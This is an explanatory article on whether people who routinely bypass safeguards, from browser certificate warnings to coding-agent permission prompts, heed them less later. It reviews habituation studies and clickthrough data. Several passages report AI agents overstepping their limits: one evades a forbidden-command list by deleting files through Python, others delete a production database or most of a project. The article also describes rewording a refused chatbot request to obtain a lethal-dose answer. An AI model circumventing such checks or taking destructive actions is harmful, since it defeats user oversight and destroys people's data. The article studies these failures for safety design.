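# Safeguards that people routinely bypass, and whether they weaken later compliance

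## Safeguards with a way past them, and the claim that they do lasting harm

In computing, a safeguard is a product feature meant to stop or slow a harmful action. Web browsers warn people about suspect sites, AI agents ask before they delete files, and chatbots decline some requests. Many safeguards are easy to bypass, and people routinely do so. Security engineers have long worried that this does lasting harm, and AI developers now share the worry. Someone who repeatedly bypasses a safeguard may come to heed it less, and other safeguards too.

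A typical case involves a coding agent, a program in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on a developer's own computer. Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk*, an essay by a working developer, describes an ordinary afternoon with one. The agent asks for the fortieth time that day whether it can run a command, and the developer again clicks Allow without really reading the request. Nothing goes wrong, because nearly all the commands are harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one of them, an agent was deleting configuration files. It repeatedly asked to run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation, and the developer approved every request without reading it.

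### How the safeguards work

Browsers, agents, chatbots and command-line tools all have safeguards of this sort, but they work in rather different ways.

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the site sends it a certificate, a small file that ties the site's encryption key to its name and is signed by an organisation that browsers trust. The browser checks the signature, the name and the expiry date. If a check fails, the browser stops loading the page and shows a full-page warning. The user can go back, or can usually click through to the site anyway. A check may fail because someone has intercepted the connection or because the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate, and the browser often cannot tell which.

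A permission prompt is a request by software for the user's approval before it acts. The language model inside an agent only produces text, so a second program, called the harness, reads the model's requests and carries them out. The harness can ask the user for approval before running a command. An example prompt in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and four possible answers. The user can say no, say yes, or say yes and reduce later prompts, either by stopping further questions about commands of that kind or by handing later reviews to an automatic classifier.

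The command shown to the user may reveal very little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In another of their reports, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displayed only the first of several chained commands. A developer could read prompts like these carefully and still approve a disastrous command, so a bad approval is not always a sign of inattention.

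Chatbot refusals have no override button, but users can sometimes get past them by rewording the request. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and the model generates a refusal from the text of the conversation, as it does any other reply, so different text can produce a different result. Someone who is refused an answer about the lethal dose of a drug might ask again, say they work as a nurse, and get one. Some companies also run separate filters over the conversation, which makes rewording less likely to work.

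Other checks can be switched off with a command-line flag, a word that the user adds to a typed command to change how it runs. Prisma's database tool stops before changes that would destroy data. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* acknowledges that the error message names the flag that bypasses this check, `--accept-data-loss`. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag disables every permission prompt, putting the agent in what is known as bypass mode. Clicking through a browser warning bypasses only that warning, but this flag can bypass hundreds of future prompts before the user knows what any of them would have been about.

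### Overrides, workarounds and why overrides exist

An override is a bypass that the safeguard's maker built in, such as the browser's link to proceed, the "don't ask again" answer or the skip-permissions flag. A workaround is a bypass that the maker did not intend users to rely on, such as rewording a request until the chatbot complies. The distinction matters for assigning blame. It also matters for research, because a browser maker can count clicks on a link it designed, but a reworded request looks much like any other request.

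Designers build ways past safeguards mainly because safeguards also fire when there is no danger. A browser that refused to open any site with an expired certificate would shut people out of many harmless ones. There are also real exceptions, such as a developer who wants to delete all the data in a throwaway test database, or a script that runs overnight with nobody at the keyboard to answer a question. Zhong and colleagues found complaints that sandboxes (closed-off areas that limit which files an agent's commands can reach) had blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors, all of which developers need for ordinary work.

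The remaining reason is commercial. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Such users will look for another product or a cruder way around the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the skip-permissions flag as one of two existing answers to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining prompts after approving many harmless ones. It also calls the flag unsafe in most situations.

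A safeguard with no override can still be bypassed. Codex at one point had a fixed list of forbidden commands, including the delete command `rm`, which applied even in its full-access mode. According to one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent got round the list by deleting files through Python. An override that turns off a protection entirely also carries risks. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

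### Three claims in one

People who say that easy overrides are harmful may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who say that a bypassable safeguard does harm may mean that it fails now. Someone who clicks past a warning about a real attack gets no protection from that warning. This is almost true by definition, and examples are common. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the developer Alexey Grigorev describes losing two and a half years of coursework from an online teaching platform in February 2026, while using Claude Code to manage his servers. He adds in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he was running it in skip-permissions mode, so it began making unwanted changes while he was still puzzling over the plan. Later that evening the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything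 listed in a particular file. This sounded sensible to him, but he had not noticed that the agent had replaced the file with one describing the live platform. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later.

The second possible meaning is that people heed the same safeguard less afterwards. The Atomic Object essay says, "You train yourself to approve." One proposed mechanism is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Of the 107 developers who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time. The researchers suspect that the true share is higher, since people are reporting on their own conduct. They may be right, but some of these developers could also be sensibly saving their attention for riskier requests. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests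 to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A developer who used to read every request and now reads only those has become less careful on average, but may be no worse at catching a dangerous command.

Grigorev, by contrast, became more cautious when the safeguard failed. After the deletion, he stopped letting agents execute any infrastructure commands and began reviewing every plan by hand. But one man's reaction to a catastrophe is weak evidence about bypasses in general, because most do no harm and so give people no reason to become more careful.

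The broadest version of the claim is that bypassing one safeguard makes people more likely to bypass others. For example, someone who has clicked through hundreds of agent prompts would become more willing to click through a browser warning. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, comes close to this claim. It warns that constant requests for approval create a high risk of "privacy fatigue", and cites earlier work for the view that such fatigue makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too many permissions.

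Erosion here means a fall in later compliance, with the same safeguard or a different one, caused by earlier bypassing. Without erosion, a warning that nine people in ten ignore still helps the tenth, so the maker may as well keep it. But if people heed the warning less each time they bypass it, every needless warning makes them less likely to heed a later, justified one, and the maker might do better to remove it. If erosion also spreads to other products, one company's careless warnings make another company's products less safe.

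### Why a high bypass rate is not erosion

Studies of warnings usually report either the clickthrough rate, which is the share of warnings after which the user proceeds anyway, or adherence, which is the share after which the user takes the safer option. The two add up to 100% if every warning ends in one of those outcomes.

People often cite a high clickthrough rate as proof of warning fatigue. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compare agent prompts to browser security and write that warning fatigue leads browser users to click through more than 90% of certificate warnings unread. That looks too high as a general figure. In the 2013 field study *Alice in Warningland*, which covered more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome, users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only a third of Firefox's.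 The rates for malware and phishing warnings were lower, at a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. The study concludes that a warning's design can matter a great deal.

Even if the figure really were 90%, it would not show whether people had become worse at heeding the warning. Suppose two offices have 100 employees each, and every employee gets the same warning once a week for ten weeks. In a third office, nobody sees the warning until week ten.

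| Office | Proceed anyway, week 1 | Proceed anyway, week 10 | Change in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | none (10% throughout) |
| B | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 | falls from 80% to 10% |
| C | no warning shown | 50 of 100 | not measurable |

A researcher who visits only in week ten finds a 90% clickthrough rate in both Office A and Office B. The staff of Office A ignored the warning from the first day, so their compliance could hardly fall. Perhaps the wording was obscure, or they needed the site for their work and had no other way to reach it. In Office B, compliance fell by 70 percentage points, but the researcher could only detect this by measuring it more than once.

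Even that drop may not all be erosion. Something else may have changed over the ten weeks, such as a deadline coming closer or a manager telling everyone that the site was fine. Comparison with Office C helps account for such changes. Its staff worked through the same ten weeks without the warnings, and half of them clicked through the first time they saw one. If the offices were alike to begin with, about 20% of C's staff would have done so in week one, so 30 points of the rise in click-throughs have nothing to do with past warnings. Earlier experience of the warning can explain at most the other 40 points.

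Comparing the offices assumes they were alike, which is a large assumption. Careless people bypass warnings in March and again in June, so a study that simply follows people will find that early bypassing predicts later bypassing even if one doesn't cause the other. Randomly assigning people to the groups deals with this. A harder problem is that Office B's staff both saw the warnings and clicked past them. Seeing a warning ten times may dull attention even if there is no button to bypass it. To isolate the effect of the override, a study needs another group that gets all ten warnings with no way to proceed.

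Approval rates for permission prompts are hard to interpret, because approving a prompt is often the right thing to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%, but if 97% of the commands were harmless, perfect reviewers would have the same rate. Experimenters can settle whether earlier approvals make people less careful later by giving everyone the same request, which the experimenters know is dangerous, and varying only what people did beforehand. Anthropic ran a test close to this by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and testers caught it less often late in a session than early on.

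Testing whether the damage spreads requires a safeguard that nobody has practised on. In the invented example, employees in Offices B and C would each get a permission prompt from a program new to all of them, asking to delete files they had never mentioned. The prompt would have to come before C's staff see their first browser warning. If clearly more people in B than in C approve the deletion, clicking through one kind of warning has probably made B's staff worse at heeding another.

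## How repeated warnings lose attention

A warning can lose its effect because people stop noticing it. Someone who sees the same warning box every morning may click it away without reading it, even on a day when the text has changed. Researchers usually attribute this to habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning. Biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. Habituation is mostly useful, because an animal that ignores harmless sights and sounds has more energy for those that matter.

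### What happens when a warning repeats

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as an automatic process of comparison that the person need not be aware of. When someone first sees a warning, their brain stores a model of it. The next time, the brain compares the warning with that model. If the two match, it suppresses its response, so the person looks less closely and relies on memory. Each further match makes the model more stable. If the warning looks different from the model, attention returns.

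While a warning is absent, people's mental model of it fades, as other memories do. When the warning returns, it looks slightly new, and their response to it partly recovers. One night is probably too short for the model to disappear.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists the standard features of habituation, two of which are relevant to daily warnings. Responses weaken faster when the stimulus comes more often, and they weaken faster, or further, after several rounds of repetition and rest. So an employee may pay attention to warnings again after a weekend, but stop sooner than the week before.

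According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, researchers largely agree on what habituation looks like, but there are still three main competing theories of how it works. Vance and colleagues present the stored model as part of the dual-process theory that Groves and Thompson published in 1970, while *The mechanism of dishabituation* credits it to a competing theory by Sokolov. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it developed. If that holds for software, someone who ignores a warning on their office computer might notice it on an unfamiliar one.

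### Attention in the brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks nerve cell activity in small regions of the brain indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When people see the same picture repeatedly, activity falls in the regions that process it, an effect neuroscientists call repetition suppression. They still debate whether the cells tire briefly or the brain responds less to what it expects, and both may contribute.

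In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used fMRI to observe people habituating to security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply by the second exposure and fell further after that, so attention may start to decline almost immediately.

Repetition also seems to dull people's response to frightening messages about as much as to boring ones. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each in random order. In most of the brain regions that responded to repetition, activity kept falling through all six viewings. A few regions, including one linked to anxiety, responded more strongly to the warnings than to the screenshots,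 but their response to both weakened at a similar rate. Activity rose in areas associated with mind wandering.

These were single sessions, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days. Each day they saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed in with 100 software screenshots. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others rotated through four variants: one had a warning symbol, one had a red background, one jiggled and one zoomed in. Each picture stayed up for three seconds while the participant rated how severe its content was. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

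The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, the number fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each further viewing of a warning, or about 0.76 over three further viewings. By the first viewing the next morning, participants had regained 0.37 on average, roughly half of that loss. Recovery may have weakened as the week went on. For example, the scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day. But a direct test for a steady decline in recovery found no evidence of one in the scans, and the eye-tracking evidence for one is thin.

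Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention. Within a day, eye fixations fell with each viewing by about 0.31 for unchanging warnings and 0.20 for varied ones. Attention did not recover more overnight for the varied warnings, though the researchers had expected it to.

Paying less attention to a warning may not lead to worse decisions because, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge, a person might recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still do the safe thing. Their participants also lay in a noisy machine looking at pictures of warnings, and had no decisions to make about them. To test whether lost attention changes behaviour, the researchers needed to study people making choices on their own devices.

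### Three weeks of permission warnings

For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told student participants that an unrelated organisation ran it. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to install three apps from the store and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

Most permissions were harmless, such as changing the phone's wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling web-browsing data. Students were told not to download any app that asked for one of these, and that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. In this experiment, adherence means turning down an app that asked for a risky permission.

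Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be included. They saw 7,248 warnings, or about 4.7 per person per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a risky permission. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two versions of the warning. For 55 students, the warning always looked the same apart from the permissions listed. For the other 47, its appearance changed each time, using 16 designs, half of them animated.

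Both groups started with 87% adherence. After three weeks, adherence had fallen to 55% among students who saw the unchanging warning, but only to 76% among those who saw the varied one. These figures track the same people over time, so the decline is real. It happened with only four or five warnings a day, far fewer than in the scanner.

### Working through the fitted model

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 2,695 decisions about risky apps to predict the log odds of adherence. The odds are the chance that someone turns the app down divided by the chance that they install it, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Models of yes-or-no choices often use this measure because log odds can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

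For the unchanging warning, the main part of the model is:

log odds of adherence = 2.082 − 0.027 × (number of warnings already seen)

At the start, the log odds are 2.082. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives odds of roughly 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. A typical student saw 71 warnings over the three weeks, which lowers the log odds by 71 × 0.027, or 1.917, to 0.165. That gives odds of about 1.18 to 1, or a probability of 54%. Both results are close to the observed 87% and 55%.

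For the varied warning, the starting value is 0.238 higher, and each warning lowers the log odds by only 0.012. The same arithmetic gives these predictions:

| Time | Warnings already seen | Adherence, unchanging warning | Adherence, varied warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 89% | 91% |
| End of week 1 | 24 | 81% | 88% |
| End of week 2 | 47 | 69% | 85% |
| End of week 3 | 71 | 54% | 81% |

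The prediction of 81% for the varied warning is higher than the 76% observed. Much of the gap comes from the higher starting value, which could easily be due to chance. If both groups start at 2.082, the prediction falls to 77%.

With the unchanging warning, predicted adherence falls by 8 percentage points in the first week, 12 in the second and 15 in the third. The drops grow because the model assumes that every warning lowers the log odds of adherence by the same amount, and equal steps in log odds produce larger percentage-point drops as adherence nears 50%. They don't show that the students were habituating faster each week. The same assumption makes the predictions less reliable much beyond the third week. The model would put adherence below 4% after 200 warnings, but responses normally level off as people habituate.

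This calculation omits other parts of the model, most notably recovery. When a student met a risky warning after at least a day's rest, the log odds of adherence were 0.787 higher, which roughly doubles the odds. At the end of the third week, that would raise predicted adherence from 54% to about 72%. The first risky app of the day may therefore have been much more likely to be turned down than the next one. But the estimate is uncertain, because it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only under a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

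The predictions are also for a typical student, and students varied a lot. The number of warnings seen, their appearance and the rest periods together explain about 10% of the variation in decisions. Adding stable differences between students, some of whom were more careful than others throughout, raises this to about 35%.

### Fatigue, habit or a decision

A fall in adherence is not proof of habituation, because tired, practised or sceptical people may also heed warnings less.

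Fatigue is the easiest of these to rule out. Although people often speak of "warning fatigue", the standard definition of habituation, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from a 2009 revision, excludes tiredness of the senses or muscles. A tired person responds less to everything, whereas a habituated person still responds to something new. Kirwan and colleagues checked for this by including 20 screenshots that appeared only once. In nearly every region they examined, these new screenshots produced more activity than the last showing of the repeated ones, so general tiredness was not the main cause. Students in the app-store experiment may have tired of their assignment, but both groups had the same one, so tiredness alone cannot explain why one group finished 21 points below the other.

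The app store experiment cannot separate the effects of habituation from those of habit. Vance and colleagues describe a habit as a learned action that a cue triggers automatically, such as tapping "accept" whenever a familiar box appears. Habituation affects whether people notice the box, and it can happen even if they never act on it. Students had plenty of practice at accepting, because nearly two-thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions and the right response was usually to install the app. A new design might have helped because students noticed it, or because it no longer triggered the practised tap. The experiment also had no group that saw the warnings but could not proceed, so it does not show whether bypassing a warning does any harm beyond that of seeing it.

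Some students may also have decided that the warnings did not matter. Nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app, and turning one down meant finding another. Vance and colleagues accept that this "crying wolf" effect, in which people learn to disbelieve a warning after false alarms, could explain some of the decline. They reply that students with the varied warning had just as little reason to believe it, yet adherence in that group stayed much higher.

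This is a good argument, but it applies to only part of the drop in adherence. Adherence fell by 32 points with the unchanging warning, and changing the appearance prevented 21 of them. Disbelief alone is a poor explanation for those 21, since making a warning red or animated doesn't make it more truthful. The group that saw varied warnings still lost the other 11 points, which could come from slower habituation, disbelief or boredom. In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, against 1.97 for the harmless ones, which is some evidence against widespread disbelief. But they had spent three weeks under instructions to regard the risky permissions as dangerous.

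People can also relax without seeing any warnings. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, describes some who became less cautious after a long period without visible harm, although they understood the threats no better than before. The study calls this "erosive habituation" and contrasts it with cases where people became less fearful because they had learned more about the risks. But habituation usually means responding less to a repeated stimulus, and without one, erosive habituation looks more like a change of belief.

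In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier paper on the five-day experiment, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) call the root cause of this loss of attention "an obligatory neurobiological response, rather than willful carelessness". The scans suggest that telling people to try harder will not be enough. But an automatic loss of attention does not necessarily lead to a bad decision, and an experiment with money at stake suggests that people keep some control.

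### Replications and newer studies

That experiment grew out of an attempt to replicate an older one. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had online workers dismiss a series of pop-ups by clicking "Yes". After 1, 3 or 20 pop-ups, or after 150 seconds of clicking for some workers, the text changed and told the worker to click "No" to finish the study early. Anyone who kept clicking "Yes" had presumably not read the new text. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the original software but left out the timed condition.

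| Pop-ups before the change | Clicked "No" at once, 2014 | Clicked "No" at once, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 106 (47%) | 28 of 99 (28%) |
| 3 | 43 of 107 (40%) | 23 of 104 (22%) |
| 20 | 24 of 114 (21%) | 14 of 94 (15%) |

The decline appeared again, but it was about half as large in percentage points. The more striking difference is in the first row, where nearly three-quarters of the 2019 workers missed the change after a single earlier pop-up, so most of the inattention was there almost from the start. The median time workers spent on the last pop-up before the change also fell, from 9.3 seconds in the one-pop-up group to 2.0 seconds in the twenty-pop-up group.

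Other workers had to move the cursor across the text before they could click "Yes". In 2014 this seemed to prevent habituation almost entirely, with 58% clicking "No" after one pop-up and 55% after twenty. In 2019 the figures were 55% and 37%. The extra step still helped people notice the change, but its effect now appeared to weaken with repetition.

Busse and colleagues then ran the version with money, on 1,236 people. In two of the three payment conditions, participants earned a few cents each time they accepted a properly signed message and lost their whole bonus if they accepted one from an unknown sender. The rate of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower with a bonus than without one. With ordinary dialogs, the rate was 16 points higher after a run of 20 safe messages than after a run of one. People therefore took more care when mistakes could lose them money, but there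 was no sign in the best-fitting model that money slowed the effect of repetition. That effect may not be pure habituation, because people in the 20-message group also met dangerous messages less often during the test. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) notes that Busse and colleagues changed both the method and the analysis, so their study only partly replicates the original.

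The three-week field experiment does not appear to have been independently replicated. Its closest successor, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two more field experiments by the same research group, on whether habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings. Few studies of AI products have followed people over time. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested notices that alert chatbot users to possible risks, but every participant had the period without visible notices first, so other changes between the two periods could have affected the results. It calls for longer trials to find out whether people still pay attention after the novelty wears off.

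Many other studies infer habituation from ignored warnings. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some researchers attribute dismissals to habituation and others to people misunderstanding the warning or the system behind it.

The app-store results may not apply directly to ordinary phone users. The participants were students with an average age of 22, and they worked from a list of forbidden permissions that the researchers had invented and Android does not use. Few people pass a quiz before installing an app, so the initial 87% is probably far higher than it would be in a real app store. The decline is more likely than the initial level to apply to ordinary users, but its speed could be quite different among people who choose their own apps and judge the risks themselves.

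Three weeks is also a short time compared with how long people see many real warnings. The students with varied warnings got four new designs every four days, so the 16 designs lasted almost exactly as long as the experiment, and nobody had time to get used to them all. The scanner study is mildly encouraging, since its four variants kept an advantage all week despite constant reuse. But a browser or phone may show the same warnings for years, and its designers cannot keep making them stranger indefinitely. In Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Vance said the trick was to vary warnings enough to hold attention without annoying people, and he advised designers to show as few as they can.

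## False alarms and the reasonable decision to ignore

People may also ignore a warning they have noticed and understood, because they don't believe it. If an office fire alarm has gone off twenty times without a fire, staff may stay at their desks the next time they hear it. Unlike habituation, this disbelief is a judgement based on evidence, and it may well be correct.

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of cases that are dangerous, is low. Suppose a browser makes a million encrypted connections and an attacker intercepts one of them. The check catches every attack but also wrongly flags one harmless connection in 1,000. The browser then shows about 1,001 warnings, of which only one, or about 0.1%, is real, even though the check is right 99.9% of the time. Halving the false alarms would raise the share of real warnings to only 0.2%.

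### When reading a warning pays

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who reject security advice are usually acting rationally. Following the advice takes everyone time, but it helps only the few who would otherwise become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, the cleanup takes just under one second per person per day. Any precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

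The result was similar for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was about 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

Herley's general rule is that advice does more good than harm only if it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. For a warning, the reduction in risk has two parts, since the danger must be real and the reader must act on it. Reading a warning therefore pays when:

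p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, d is the chance that reading the warning leads the person to avoid it, L is the loss if they don't avoid it, and c is the time and effort of reading the warning.

In the browser example, p = 0.001. If half of readers would recognise a real danger (d = 0.5) and reading takes 10 seconds, reading is worthwhile only if L is more than 10 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. Someone who expects an attack to take up an afternoon on the phone to their bank would therefore do better to click through unread, but someone who could lose a year's work would do better to read.

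Whether ignoring a warning is reasonable can also depend on whose losses count. Herley notes that American banks generally refunded stolen money, so customers risked little of their own. An employee who clicks through a warning at work may similarly save their own time while their employer bears the risk. The rule also assumes that people who don't read the warning will proceed. Turning back every time without reading would be just as quick, and safer, but it would keep people from visiting many harmless sites.

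Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm, and he concluded that practically all such warnings were false alarms. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, because a site without one triggers no certificate warning. If practically none of the warnings are real, spending even two seconds reading one wastes the user's time.

But people saved by a warning will rarely find out, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence. Attackers may also avoid triggering the warning because some people heed it. If everyone clicked through, attackers would have more reason to intercept connections with a fake certificate, and p would rise. So ignoring the warning may be sensible for each user only while enough others heed it. Herley accepts that certificates are still necessary, even if every warning that users see is false.

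### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

In the same year, Sunshine and colleagues published *Crying Wolf*, an experiment on how people respond to certificate warnings. *Alice in Warningland* summarises the results. The 100 participants looked up information on websites, and 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning on their bank's site. Firefox 3 had a new warning that was harder to bypass, and 55% of its users clicked through. On a university library's site, the rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. People may have been slightly more careful with their bank, but the browser made a much bigger difference.

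A replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found clickthrough rates of 80% for Firefox 3.5 and 72% for Internet Explorer 7. More than 40% of its participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Wang and colleagues' figure of more than 90% for browser warnings looks much closer to these early laboratory results than to any rate measured in ordinary use.

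### What 25 million warnings showed

*Alice in Warningland* used telemetry, the usage statistics that some people let their browser send to its maker, instead of a laboratory study. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt counted how often Firefox and Chrome users proceeded past three kinds of full-page warning.

| Warning | Firefox clickthrough rate | Chrome clickthrough rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
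| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The figure for Firefox's certificate warning is the least reliable, because it is based on about 11,000 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions. Chrome's figure is based on nearly 17 million warnings.

Akhawe and Felt concluded that browser warnings can work. Most people heeded five of the six, which is evidence against the popular view that users will click through anything. The pattern also roughly fits Herley's argument. Malware and phishing warnings relied on a Google list of dangerous sites that was very rarely wrong, while certificate warnings often resulted from harmless mistakes by a site's owner. In both browsers, people were much more likely to heed the malware and phishing warnings.

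Chrome's malware warning had three times the clickthrough rate of Firefox's even though both browsers used the same list, so accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that Chrome blocked a whole page if it loaded anything, such as an advertisement, from a listed site, while Firefox silently blocked only the dangerous part. Chrome users therefore saw more warnings about well-known websites and might not have believed those warnings.

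Chrome's certificate warning also showed the specific error. The most common error, in 56% of warnings, was a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust, and users clicked through 81.8% of these warnings. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% of warnings, and users clicked through 57.4% of them. Users also clicked through untrusted-issuer warnings faster. About half of those decisions took less than 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

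Akhawe and Felt present this as a sign of warning fatigue. It could be, but browsers show the same warning on every visit to a site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer, so regular visitors may have already decided that the site is safe. An expired certificate can trigger a warning on a site that worked normally the day before. The data do not track individuals over time, so they cannot show whether people became less likely to heed warnings.

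### Why Chrome's rate was twice Firefox's

The number of clicks is one of several possible causes of the 37-point gap between the two certificate warnings. Bypassing Firefox's warning took three clicks and Chrome's took one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this mattered much. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet users still bypassed Chrome's at a higher rate.

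Part of the gap may come from which warnings the researchers counted. Chrome had a built-in list of important sites, such as PayPal, where users could not bypass certificate warnings, and the study excluded those warnings. Firefox had few such restrictions, so its count included more warnings from important sites. If people are especially careful on those sites, this would lower Firefox's bypass rate. The researchers estimated the effect at no more than 15 percentage points.

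Firefox remembered when a user chose to proceed past a certificate warning, while Chrome showed its warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who meets two sites with certificate errors, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. In Firefox, she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%, though her choices are the same. Repeated warnings might also have tired Chrome's users, but Chrome's rate would be higher even without fatigue.

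Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues thought that differences between Chrome and Firefox users explained only a few points of the gap in the browsers' clickthrough rates. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* reports their test of the warnings' appearance, in which randomly chosen Chrome users saw a copy of Firefox's warning. The clickthrough rate was 56.1%, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. Adding Firefox's final confirmation box might have lowered the rate by another 8 points, so design explained between 12 and 20 points of the gap. Firefox's picture of a policeman made no difference. The researchers suspected that the lower rate came from the wording, layout or default button.

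### Trusting the site more than the warning

People's beliefs about a website can also outweigh the warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed nearly 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history, compared with 13.1% for other sites.

The researchers then surveyed about 1,400 online workers, asking what they would do if a malware warning appeared on the way to YouTube or to an obscure blog. In the four versions of the survey where participants simply chose whether to proceed, 31% to 38% said they would continue to YouTube, and 3% to 8% said they would continue to the blog. Several said the warning was probably a mistake because YouTube was well known. The situation was hypothetical, but the field data are consistent with these answers.

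Trusting a site because past visits were safe is reasonable, but here it leads to the wrong answer. Criminals do break into reputable sites and use them to spread malware, and Chrome's malware warnings were almost always right. A hundred safe visits are good evidence that a site is normally safe, but not that it is free of malware today.

Two incidents in February 2013 suggest that belief in a warning can change within a day. On 4 February, hackers compromised an advertising network's homepage, and Chrome showed malware warnings on several major news sites. The company called the warnings a false alarm, news outlets repeated the claim, and users clicked through 15% of that day's warnings. Five days later a similar incident affected YouTube and ABC News, but this time journalists told people to heed the warning. The clickthrough rate fell to 8%, then returned to 15% once the warnings on popular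 sites stopped. Almuhimedi and colleagues rightly treat this as anecdotal, since the incidents may have differed in other ways, but gradual habituation can hardly explain such a quick fall and recovery.

### Browser warnings since 2013

These clickthrough rates are more than a decade old and describe warnings that browser makers have since replaced, such as Chrome's certificate warning, which Google redesigned in 2014. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, report that better designs had raised adherence, though it could still be higher. They surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. People gave many different reasons for their decisions, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. However, a survey like this detects disbelief better than inattention, because people who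 click without thinking may invent a reason when asked.

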